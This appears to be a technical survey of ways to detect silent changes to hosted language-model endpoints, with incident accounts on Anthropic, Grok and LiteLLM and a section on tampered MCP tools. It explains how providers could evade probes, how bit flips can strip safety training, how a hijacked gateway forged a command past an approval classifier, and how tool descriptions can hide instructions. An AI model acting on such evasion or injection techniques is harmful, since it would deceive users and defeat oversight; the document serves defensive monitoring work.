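LoRA updates were harder for all three methods to detect because they change the weights much less per step than ordinary training does. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step.

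LT's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities. Of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned them. A provider can also block the method by refusing requests for very short replies. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. This makes each probe more expensive, but there is no evidence that OpenAI meant to prevent monitoring.

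### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used LT to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each window of 24 hourly replies with the window before it, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. With hourly tests, an ordinary 5% threshold would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each unchanged endpoint.

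Even with this strict rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero across OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights does not oblige a provider to keep serving them unchanged, though customers might expect open-weight models to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights.

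The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change, so the field study's false-positive rate is unknown.

At least one of the 37 was probably harmless. On an endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

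### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these endpoints called B3IT. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost identical scores, and relies on how such ties behave at low temperature.

Suppose two tokens tie and a small change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01. The odds between them become $e^{0.01/T}$ to 1, where $T$ is the temperature. At temperature 1, the split moves from 50–50 to 50.25% against 49.75%, and a tester would need about 360,000 replies for that shift to reach three standard errors. At temperature 0.001, the odds are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, so the other token almost never appears. Ten replies would be enough to detect the change, because an unchanged tie would produce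 ten identical replies only 0.2% of the time.

Without a tie, lowering the temperature instead hides small changes. If one token leads by 0.5, it appears in about 62% of replies at temperature 1 and in practically all of them at temperature 0.001. After a shift of 0.01, it still appears in practically all replies at the lower temperature.

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this holds in general and call it a phase transition. For two tokens, the strength of the evidence in one reply is

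$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first token and $\delta$ is the small change in the gap between the two scores. As $T$ falls, dividing by $T^2$ magnifies any change. On a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at one quarter, so the evidence grows without limit. If one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks exponentially, much faster than $T^2$ does, and the evidence falls to zero. The theorem covers almost every direction in which the weights could move, so the tester doesn't need to know what kind of change to expect.

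Although exact ties almost never occur in theory, rounding and the small variations that batching causes make them common in practice. This noise complicates other tests, but it reveals border inputs because, at temperature zero, it decides which of two nearly equal tokens the server returns. If more servers adopt routines that give identical results whatever the batch size, border inputs will probably be harder to find. On such a server, though, a tester could check whether the replies are still identical.

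### Finding border inputs and watching them

The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those whose first output token varies. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear within three replies 75% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that trying each prompt three times always takes fewer requests per border input found than trying it twice, and that a fourth try lowers the number further only if more than 75% of prompts are border inputs.

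The tester then collects 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt. If a tie is unchanged, its prompt still gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, so one such result is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do this by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so a change is then the more likely explanation.

On TinyChange, with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that reads only text, a version of MET at temperature zero, cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. LT was still somewhat better for endpoints that return log probabilities.

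The researchers searched 131 inexpensive endpoints on OpenRouter, covering 78 models and 34 providers, to find out how often the method is usable. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints. Doubling the number of prompts raised this to 76%, and including models that answer only after some reasoning raised it to 78%. They found all five on 69%.

The method therefore failed on 29 of the 131 endpoints. On two of these, both Amazon-hosted copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the service hid the model's reasoning, so the tester never saw the first token. This would happen with any model whose provider hides its reasoning. On the other 27, the search found no ties. Success also depends on who runs the model. In an earlier search, the researchers found border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own service but none on Amazon's after nearly 15,000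 requests.

Border inputs seldom carry over from one model to another. A border input for one model was hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model (odds ratio 1.07). The odds ratio was 2.4 between two providers of the same model. A tester therefore has to search each endpoint separately, although the search costs less than a cent.

In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog for January 29, when the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two others, on DeepSeek endpoints at other companies, may reflect a similar replacement. The causes of the remaining five are unknown.

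The researchers counted a change only if the old and new patterns each lasted at least four days. This rule filters out noise, but it also excludes tampering that lasts only a day or two.

### An ancestor: sensitive-sample fingerprinting

Testing with inputs that are sensitive to small changes in a model predates today's language models. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) considers a customer who trains an image classifier, uploads it to a cloud provider and wants to know whether the provider still runs the same weights. The customer has the original, so the test compares the service with a known good copy, not just with the service's past behaviour.

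For a small change $\Delta w$ in the weights $W$, the output for an image $x$ changes by roughly the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, multiplied by $\Delta w$. The customer therefore starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels slightly to maximise

$$\left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2,$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output. The result is a sensitive sample. One such image can miss a change, because a neuron that it leaves inactive hides any alteration to the weights connected to it. He and colleagues therefore chose sets of images that together activate as many neurons as possible.

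One test used a face recogniser with a backdoor that made it misidentify people only when a particular pattern appeared in the picture. Two sensitive samples detected the alteration 99.8% of the time, even though neither contained the pattern. On a traffic-sign classifier altered to misread stop signs, two sensitive samples detected practically every alteration, while two ordinary images detected 10.6%. Compression was harder to detect. When a model's weights were rounded from 32 bits to 8, one sample detected the change about half the time, and six detected it 99.5% of the time.

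He et al. report no false positives, because an unchanged classifier returned the same label for the same image every time. Served language models are less consistent, so LT and B3IT need repeated replies and statistics. Computing sensitive samples also requires the model's weights, whereas a tester can find border inputs by sending prompts.

The 2018 paper argues that an attacker could hardly tell sensitive samples from natural images, but *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can distinguish them. Hoque and colleagues studied a dishonest provider who keeps the original model to answer suspected tests and uses the altered one for all other queries.

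Their central argument is short. Suppose that a tampered model changes the label of 50% of test images but only 10% of ordinary ones. The provider can run each incoming image through both the original and a tampered copy, and treat it as a test if the labels differ. This catches 50% of the tests and correctly passes 90% of the ordinary images, for an average accuracy of 70%. In general, if the two rates differ by $\Delta$, the provider can achieve at least

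$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}.$$

The more sensitive the test images are, the easier they are to recognise. For the 2018 method, this formula guarantees only 52.9%, barely better than guessing. But a trained detector caught 99.8% of the method's test images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary ones, mostly because generating such images leaves other traces. Against a provider with that detector, the customer would need about 151,400 sensitive images to be 95% sure of seeing ten changed labels, compared with 221 ordinary images.

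Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their numbers do not apply to language models. But even without a trained detector, a provider could notice an hourly request that consists of "x" and asks for one token. It could then hide a change by answering that request with the old model's stored log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would, a concern that may deter a company but not an intruder.

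### Weights corrupted in memory

A Rowhammer attack on a GPU's memory changes the copy of the weights held there but not the weights file, so the file's checksum (a short number computed from its contents) still matches. *FATCAT* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and Ollama, do not check the weights once they are in memory, so the damage persists until the server restarts and loads the weights again.

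Compressed models store scale factors, each of which multiplies a whole block of weights, so corrupting one four-byte factor can distort the entire block. An attacker can choose what to corrupt in advance by searching a public copy of the model for the part whose removal reduces refusals most and usefulness least.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposes an active test for such faults that runs inside the server. The server passes a fixed input through the model and compares the numbers from the last layer with a stored copy. Any difference indicates corruption. The researchers flipped single random bits in ten open-weight models, 500,000 times in each. With a 200-token test input, the check detected 91% to 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, and slowed the server by 1% to 7.7% when run after every user request. The flips it missed were mostly in the least significant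 digits and had no meaningful effect on the model's predictions. On one small model, the check also caught every instance of two published attacks that flip 5 to 25 chosen bits to remove a model's safety training.

Detection depends heavily on the length of the test input. With a single token, the same check caught only 8% to 48% of single-bit flips, even though it had exact access to the model's internal numbers. LT also uses a very short input and measures only a few noisy log probabilities, so it would probably miss many single flips, though it might do better against an attack that flips several important bits.

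Nobody has shown whether probes from outside can detect corrupted memory. TinyChange contains models with noise, deleted weights and extra training, but none with flipped bits, and LM-Fix reads numbers that an outside user never sees. LM-Fix also relies on exact equality, so an operator would have to make sure batching doesn't change the last digits of the result.

An operator can instead check the weights directly, without sending the model any input. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that computes a secret code from the most important weights and continuously compares it with a stored version. The comparison detects an attack but doesn't show which weights changed. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that such schemes, developed for smaller networks, do not transfer directly to language models because these have so many weights.

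Some corruption affects only certain users. Servers often store intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* examines bit flips in this shared cache. Every request reads the weights, but a corrupted cache entry affects only requests with the same opening text. A probe consisting of "x" would miss corruption in an entry that holds a company's system prompt, because only a probe that begins with that prompt would read the entry. The researchers reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a fix, but the maintainers declined it because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

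### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that an endpoint's behaviour changed and roughly when, but not why, so a hardware change and an intruder's new weights could raise the same alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with a baseline. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about Parasail, a company that hosts open-weight models. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had moved the model to another hardware supplier.

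Incidents in 2025 had varied causes. Altered instructions changed what users received from xAI's Grok, and infrastructure bugs changed what they received from Anthropic. If a provider kept a public record of updates, as Together AI does with its changelog, customers could set aside alarms that match an announced change. Without such a record, according to *Silent Updates* (2026), the system a provider serves may no longer match its compliance documents.

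The significance of an alarm also depends on how often the endpoint has triggered alarms before. In November 2025, Stability Monitor compared several providers of Kimi K2. The endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one on nearly every check. A customer would have had reason to investigate an alarm at Moonshot but would have learned almost nothing from another one at DeepInfra.

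The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that an endpoint has not been tampered with, because the tampering may predate the baseline. A router that has substituted a cheaper model since its first day will look stable. Stability Monitor also adopts the latest replies as its new baseline after each alarm, so a lasting attack causes only one alarm, which a customer may dismiss as a routine update.

Partial substitution can also stay below the threshold. If a provider sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to another model, the average log probabilities move by only that share of the difference between the models. If the two models' values for "x" differ by 4 on average, $S$ is about $4\varepsilon$, and at least 25% of requests would have to go to the substitute to reach the field study's threshold of 1.0. By the same arithmetic, with hourly probes and 24-hour windows, a complete switch that lasted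 less than six hours would not reach the threshold.

A probe may miss a change that depends on a trigger. If a router rewrites install commands only in coding sessions, the reply to "x" stays the same. A backdoor in the weights is somewhat easier to notice, because installing it usually alters many weights, which can change the reply to a probe that doesn't contain the trigger. The face recogniser's backdoor was found this way. But the tester needs a baseline from before the alteration, and an attacker can build some backdoors that no practical number of queries will find.

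## Incidents of 2025 and 2026: how each came to light

In three incidents of 2025 and 2026, part of an AI service changed without its users' knowledge, and no planned test exposed the change. User complaints led Anthropic to find faults that had made some of Claude's replies worse for weeks. Users of the social network X noticed within hours that something had changed in xAI's chatbot Grok. An engineer found malware in the router program LiteLLM because the malware crashed a laptop. Any account of what a well-designed probe could have shown in each case is inference.

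### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own service, Amazon's and Google's. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025.

The longest of them began on August 5, when some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. The replies to these requests were worse. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributes requests among its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, and it reached all of Amazon's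 service by September 18.

On August 25, a configuration error began affecting Anthropic's own servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English reply could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the configuration change on September 2.

The last fault was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the servers used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens, and a bug in the shortcut sometimes discarded the most probable one. The bug depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before it, and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic had noticed a related error in December 2024 and added a workaround, which also hid this bug. In late August 2025 its engineers removed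 the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause of the earlier error. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though the engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. The fix for the routing fault came 30 days after the fault began.

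By September 9, Anthropic had responded to accusations that it was lowering quality to save money. In a short notice, it denied ever deliberately lowering quality because of demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who sees only the model's replies can't tell whether that denial is true.

Throughout this period, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations on Claude, had engineers spot-check replies, and released changes to a small group first. According to Anthropic, the evaluations missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. One wrong token in the middle of a long solution may leave the final answer correct, and a benchmark that grades only the final answer will then count the solution as correct.

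The company's privacy rules also prevented engineers from freely reading conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a problem. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random decline. Complaints spiked on August 29, the day of the load balancing change, but nobody immediately connected the two.

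Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It added a check for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the shortcut with an exact method, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

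### What better probes could have shown at Anthropic (inference)

The routing fault was a natural experiment in partial substitution because it sent a small share of requests to a system that performed worse than the advertised one. Nobody was hiding it, and the people looking for it controlled the servers. If an attacker diverted 0.8% of requests and tried to conceal it, the diversion would presumably be harder to find.

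By the formula for missed triggers, an outside tester in mid-August would have needed 373 probes for a 95% chance that at least one reached a wrong server. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. But the tester would also have had to recognise the bad reply. Suppose that the right servers answered 95% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 80%. For a 5% false-positive rate and 95% detection, the tester would need roughly:

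| Where the questions go | Questions needed |
|---|---:|
| Through the normal route, 0.8% misdirected | 360,000 |
| Through the normal route, 16% misdirected | 1,100 |
| Straight to the wrong servers | 50 |

Only the operator can send questions directly to a chosen group of servers, which is a large advantage. The questions would also have to be short, because those servers may have correctly handled the long prompts they were meant for.

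Anthropic's "sticky" routing would also have made outside testing harder. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too, so a tester who asked all 373 questions in one conversation would have sampled little more than one server. The tester would have needed a new conversation for each question, and several accounts or locations if the routing also depended on those.

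Passive observation could have found this fault with less effort than probes. Anthropic later calculated the misdirected share for a single hour, so it presumably recorded which server handled each request. A daily count of short requests on the long-prompt servers would have revealed the problem in the first week, without anyone reading a conversation. Software could also have detected the stray characters by counting Thai letters in replies to English prompts and reporting only the total.

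Probes are better suited to the token selection bug. A tester could ask questions with only one plausible next token, such as the next letter of the alphabet, and stop the reply there so that the model can't correct a mistake in later tokens. But because the bug depended on batch size, these probes might never have triggered it on an idle test machine. They would have had to run on busy production servers, as Anthropic's new evaluations do.

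The stray characters and the token-selection bug did not affect the copies of Claude at Amazon and Google. In the last week of August, a tester who used Anthropic's own service as the reference might therefore have flagged an honest router that bought Claude from Amazon. A second reference from another platform would have shown that the official copies differed, but not which one was faulty.

### Grok's altered instructions

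On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that answers users on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised and directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including a baseball podcast's request for a player's statistics.

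X users saw the odd replies because Grok posts its answers in public. Gizmodo reports that xAI published its explanation on Thursday night, less than two days after the change. The company said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the altered wording.

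xAI promised safeguards to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. It also posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for biased replies in February. On another occasion, xAI reversed prompt changes after Grok generated racist responses. Grok also generated replies questioning the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI did not clarify whether the May 14 change was the reason. When an operator admits to a hidden change, outsiders have little basis for deciding which other strange replies it explains.

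### What probes could have shown on X (inference)

Sending the bot a few harmless questions every hour would probably have exposed the May 14 change by early morning. xAI has not published the share of replies that mentioned South Africa, but if it was a third, eight unrelated questions would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one such reply. The tester would not have needed reference answers for comparison, because South Africa is plainly irrelevant to a question about, for example, baseball statistics.

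Probes would have had to go through X to detect the change, because it affected the bot's prompt there. A developer who sent requests to the same model with a different system prompt would probably have seen nothing unusual. A test that identifies the model would also have passed, because the model was still Grok.

Probes would have revealed this alteration at most a few hours sooner, because it was so conspicuous. Users would find it much harder to notice a prompt that slanted only the answers about one election or one company, since most people ask such a question once and have no earlier answer to compare. A tester who had stored Grok's replies to a few hundred questions on contested subjects could compare new replies with the old ones, but would still miss changes on subjects the questions didn't cover.

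xAI itself had a simpler option. Software could compare the prompt in use with the last approved version every minute and report any difference, whatever its effect on the replies. xAI gave the time of the change to the nearest quarter of an hour, so it presumably had a record from which such a check could work. An employee who can alter the approved version as well could still defeat the check, so somebody else would have to control it.

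Anyone can now read the prompts on GitHub and notice an announced change, but they can't confirm from GitHub alone that the bot on X is using the same text.

### The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call models from more than a hundred providers using a single format. A company can run it as a shared gateway that holds the keys for all of them. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index most Python programmers install packages from. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the machine, encrypted them and sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

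Callum McMahon of the AI company FutureSearch discovered the LiteLLM compromise, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that McMahon had installed LiteLLM indirectly, through a code editor plugin that depended on it and automatically fetched the newest version. The malware ran every time Python started and also started Python itself, so each copy launched another. This mistake by the attackers filled the laptop with about 11,000 processes.

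FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) gives the times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | Attackers upload the second malicious version |
| 10:58 | The plugin installs it on McMahon's laptop |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:13 | McMahon starts investigating with Claude Code |
| 11:40 | They find the malware in the LiteLLM package |
| 11:58 | A fresh download confirms that PyPI is still distributing it |
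| 12:02 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |

Claude Code at first judged the evidence harmless. It recognised the encoded commands as a normal way of passing code to Python and concluded that a coding session was stuck in a loop. McMahon kept asking it to look further, and a search of the installed packages eventually found the malicious file.

Routine integrity checks would not have stopped the installation, because the package's list of contents included the malicious file with a checksum, so the download matched what the attackers had published. But the LiteLLM project normally marks each release on GitHub, and neither malicious version had a matching entry there. A program that compared the package index with GitHub could probably have raised an alarm within minutes of the upload.

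The accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine. McMahon's successful download at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload, rules out the 40-minute figure. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in that time, and InfoQ over 40,000. PyPI's count is probably better because it runs the index, though not every download necessarily led to a compromise.

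Trend Micro, a security company, argues that without the attackers' mistake, nobody would have noticed the LiteLLM malware and the attackers would still be stealing credentials. It is plausible that nobody would have noticed for the first few hours. But PyPI describes a related attack on another package, telnyx, that was first reported after 1 hour 45 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because researchers were already on the alert, but it suggests that a quieter version of the LiteLLM malware would have lasted longer, though not indefinitely.

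The explanation of how the attackers obtained the right to publish is also partly inference. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system with access to its publishing credentials. LiteLLM had not specified which version of the scanner to use, so a compromised one could have entered unnoticed. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* checked the build logs for a compromised version, but in every run it sampled from March 19 to 24, the version offered was clean. The scanner may still have been the cause, by a route that those logs don't cover.

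### Flaws that let a user take over the gateway

The March attack put malware into LiteLLM before people installed it. Researchers also found that ordinary copies had flaws an attacker could use against a running gateway.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* (2026) describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run any program on the gateway's machine. From there, an attacker could read all the conversations and keys that passed through it and rewrite the model's replies. Obsidian reported the flaws on February 19, and LiteLLM released the last of the fixes on April 25.

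To show what rewriting could do, the researchers connected Claude Code to a compromised gateway. Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier, rather than the developer, approves each command. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a command chosen by the attacker. It also altered the information sent for the safety check to make the command appear acceptable, then removed the traces from the next request to the provider. The attacker gained control of the developer's computer. The code responsible does not appear in LiteLLM's administration pages.

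The Hacker News (2026) notes that this was a demonstration, not an attack seen in the wild. Attackers have exploited other LiteLLM flaws, one within 36 hours of its disclosure in April. Another is in the function that tests the connection to a tool endpoint, the same function that visitors to the decoy inference server tried to use to steal credentials. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that attackers were exploiting this second flaw on real gateways, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), but no details of those attacks are available.

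In October, the security company Check Point published two more flaws, which LiteLLM had already fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one let any user reach administrative functions and take over the gateway. The other let a malicious user make the gateway send requests to their own server. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that those requests carried the provider keys of the company running the gateway, so the attacker could copy the keys and use that company's accounts without breaking into OpenAI or Anthropic.

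### The second malicious release

On October 21, 2026, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM that, like the March version, stole credentials. It was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and in the project's ready-made container images for 2 hours 34 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

This time, comparing PyPI with the project's own release process would have been less useful, because the attackers now controlled that process, even though LiteLLM had strengthened it after March. In a later post, LiteLLM (2026) states that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. However, the container image's build records named the source as "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". A person could easily overlook the extra hyphen, but a program that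 compared the names exactly would have caught it.

The attackers used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used one to change the release process, another to approve the release, and the third to delete records of the process, which left investigators with fewer logs. LiteLLM believes that the attackers had found the engineers' login tokens in the logs of its internal gateway. Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in text that passes through the gateway, and a gateway that stores full replies stores the token too. Detailed logs help a company investigate tampering, but they can also give an intruder login tokens unless the company removes secrets before storing them.

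These details come from the day of the attack and its aftermath. LiteLLM (2026) later warned that some of its updates that day were inaccurate or incomplete. At that stage, the company suspected, but had not confirmed, that a recently patched flaw had given access to its internal gateway.

### Which LiteLLM attacks a probe could reveal (inference)

How much a probe could have shown depends on whether the attacker altered replies or only stole keys.

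| Attack | Known use by attackers | Effect on replies | What a probe could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases of March and October | Yes | None reported | Nothing in the replies; a canary credential could reveal the theft |
| Commands run through the connection test | Yes, details unknown | Unknown | Nothing, unless the attacker goes on to alter replies |
| Takeover of the gateway and forged commands | Demonstration only | A command the model never wrote | An unexpected command after a harmless message |
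| Requests sent to the attacker's server | None reported | Probably none for other users | Probably nothing |

The forged command in Obsidian's demonstration is the clearest case for an active test. A tester could connect an agent to the gateway in a sandbox, type "hello", and see whether the agent tries to run anything. An untampered model would have no reason to return a command, so the tester doesn't need a reference for comparison. But an attacker who controls the gateway can see which account each request comes from and could leave the tester's requests unaltered, so the probes should come from ordinary developers' accounts at irregular times.

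Passive observation might also work here if the developer keeps a separate log. In the demonstration, the gateway removed the traces from what it sent to the provider, but the agent on the developer's machine still received the forged command. Comparing the agent's log with the provider's record of the same reply would show the difference. The gateway's own log can't be used instead of the agent's, because the attacker can edit it.

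A canary credential would have helped only after the malicious releases were no longer available. Help Net Security reports that in October the attackers began trying out stolen Amazon Web Services keys about four and a half hours after taking them. Even a key stolen in the first minute would have triggered an alarm only after 16:00 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the last malicious copy was gone. But a company would have learned from the alarm that its own keys were among those stolen, which it can't learn from a public warning about LiteLLM. That information was slow to emerge after the March attack. The security company Hudson Rock didn't publish its analysis linking a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains until August.

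Replies that looked normal on the day of infection might have been altered later. The March malware tried to install a lasting backdoor, and part of the October malware repeatedly checked a file on GitHub for the address of further programs to run. The file was empty when researchers looked at it on October 21, but the attackers could later have added the address of a program that rewrites replies. A company that had installed either version would therefore have needed to rebuild the machine and replace its keys, even if the gateway did well on a test.

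## Testing tool endpoints: changed descriptions, forged results and hidden side effects

A tool endpoint can do harm while returning the reply the user expects. In September 2025, an email tool called postmark-mcp sent its users' messages as they asked and also sent a hidden copy of each one to its developer. Tool endpoints are harder to test than models because a test call can send a real email or spend money.

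### What an agent exchanges with a tool

An agent's software usually starts by requesting a list of tools from the endpoint, as Padilla (2026) explains in *Exposed by Design*. For each tool, the endpoint returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The software adds this list to the model's context, forwards the model's tool calls to the endpoint and returns the results to the model. Because the model reads the descriptions before it writes any arguments, whoever writes a description can influence what the agent does.

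The user's software can log all these messages, but they don't show what the endpoint does between receiving a call and returning a result. If the endpoint is local, meaning a package on the user's own machine, the operating system can also record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. The user sees only the messages when the endpoint is remote, because it runs on someone else's machine. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 endpoints in the official MCP registry in August 2026, of which half were remote only and 44% were local only.

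For a tool that sends email, tampering could take these forms:

| Tampering | Example | What the client's log shows | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The description tells the model to read a password file before sending | The instructions | Search the descriptions |
| Changed description | The endpoint adds those instructions after the user has approved the tool | The new text | Compare with a stored hash |
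| Forged result | The endpoint discards the email and reports success | Only the false report | Make a call with a known answer |
| Hidden side effect | The endpoint sends the email and a secret copy | A true report of success | Plant data, run the tool in a monitored sandbox, or consult the email service's records |

### Hidden instructions in descriptions

Tool descriptions arrive in full, so a user can check them for hidden instructions without calling any tool. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched the source code of 14,353 endpoints from the official registry for phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions or hide an action from the user. The search found none, from which Kraishan calculates that at most 0.03% of endpoints contain them. That limit is probably too low, because the search recovered tool descriptions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories.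 Counting only those repositories, the $3/n$ approximation gives a limit of about 0.07%. An attacker could also evade the search by using phrases that are not on the list.

Other surveys did find suspicious descriptions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) flagged 18 listings in four other registries, but most of the suspicious tools were described as demonstrations of the attack. Padilla tested 414 live endpoints and listed 47 under "tool poisoning", but not all of these are cases of hidden instructions, because the category also includes definitions that change during a session. On this evidence, hidden instructions are rare in the official registry, at least in their obvious form.

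### Descriptions that change after approval

An endpoint can pass a review with harmless tool descriptions and replace them later, an attack that security researchers call a rug pull. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), current MCP clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Kraishan examined all 72,606 version records in the MCP registry and found that none contained tool definitions, so users can't detect a change by comparing a tool with its registry record.

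A stored hash solves most of the problem of changed tool descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the software stores a hash of its name, description and schema, along with a copy of the text. Each time the endpoint sends its tool list again, the software recomputes the hash. If the hash differs, the software blocks the tool until the user has compared the old text with the new. The check is passive because the agent requests the list anyway, and it detects even a one-character change.

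The hash has to cover a tool's whole definition, including its description. Padilla's test requests the tool list twice, at least 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and compares each tool's name and a hash of its schema. As Padilla describes it, this comparison might miss a change to the description alone. The test would also miss a change made a week later, which a client that stores its hashes would catch.

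Most alerts would come from honest updates, which the hash can't distinguish from attacks. No registry data exist on changes to tool definitions, so the number of alerts is uncertain. The nearest figure is from *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026), which found that 3.3% of endpoints changed their registry description within 30 days. If tool definitions changed at the same rate, a user with 20 endpoints would have to review a change about every six weeks.

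Checking every endpoint this way is better than periodically re-auditing the ones that change most. Bharti ranked endpoints by how often they had changed before. Auditing the top 5% caught only about 20% of the already known endpoints whose descriptions changed next. It caught about 10% of all endpoints whose descriptions changed, because many of those were new.

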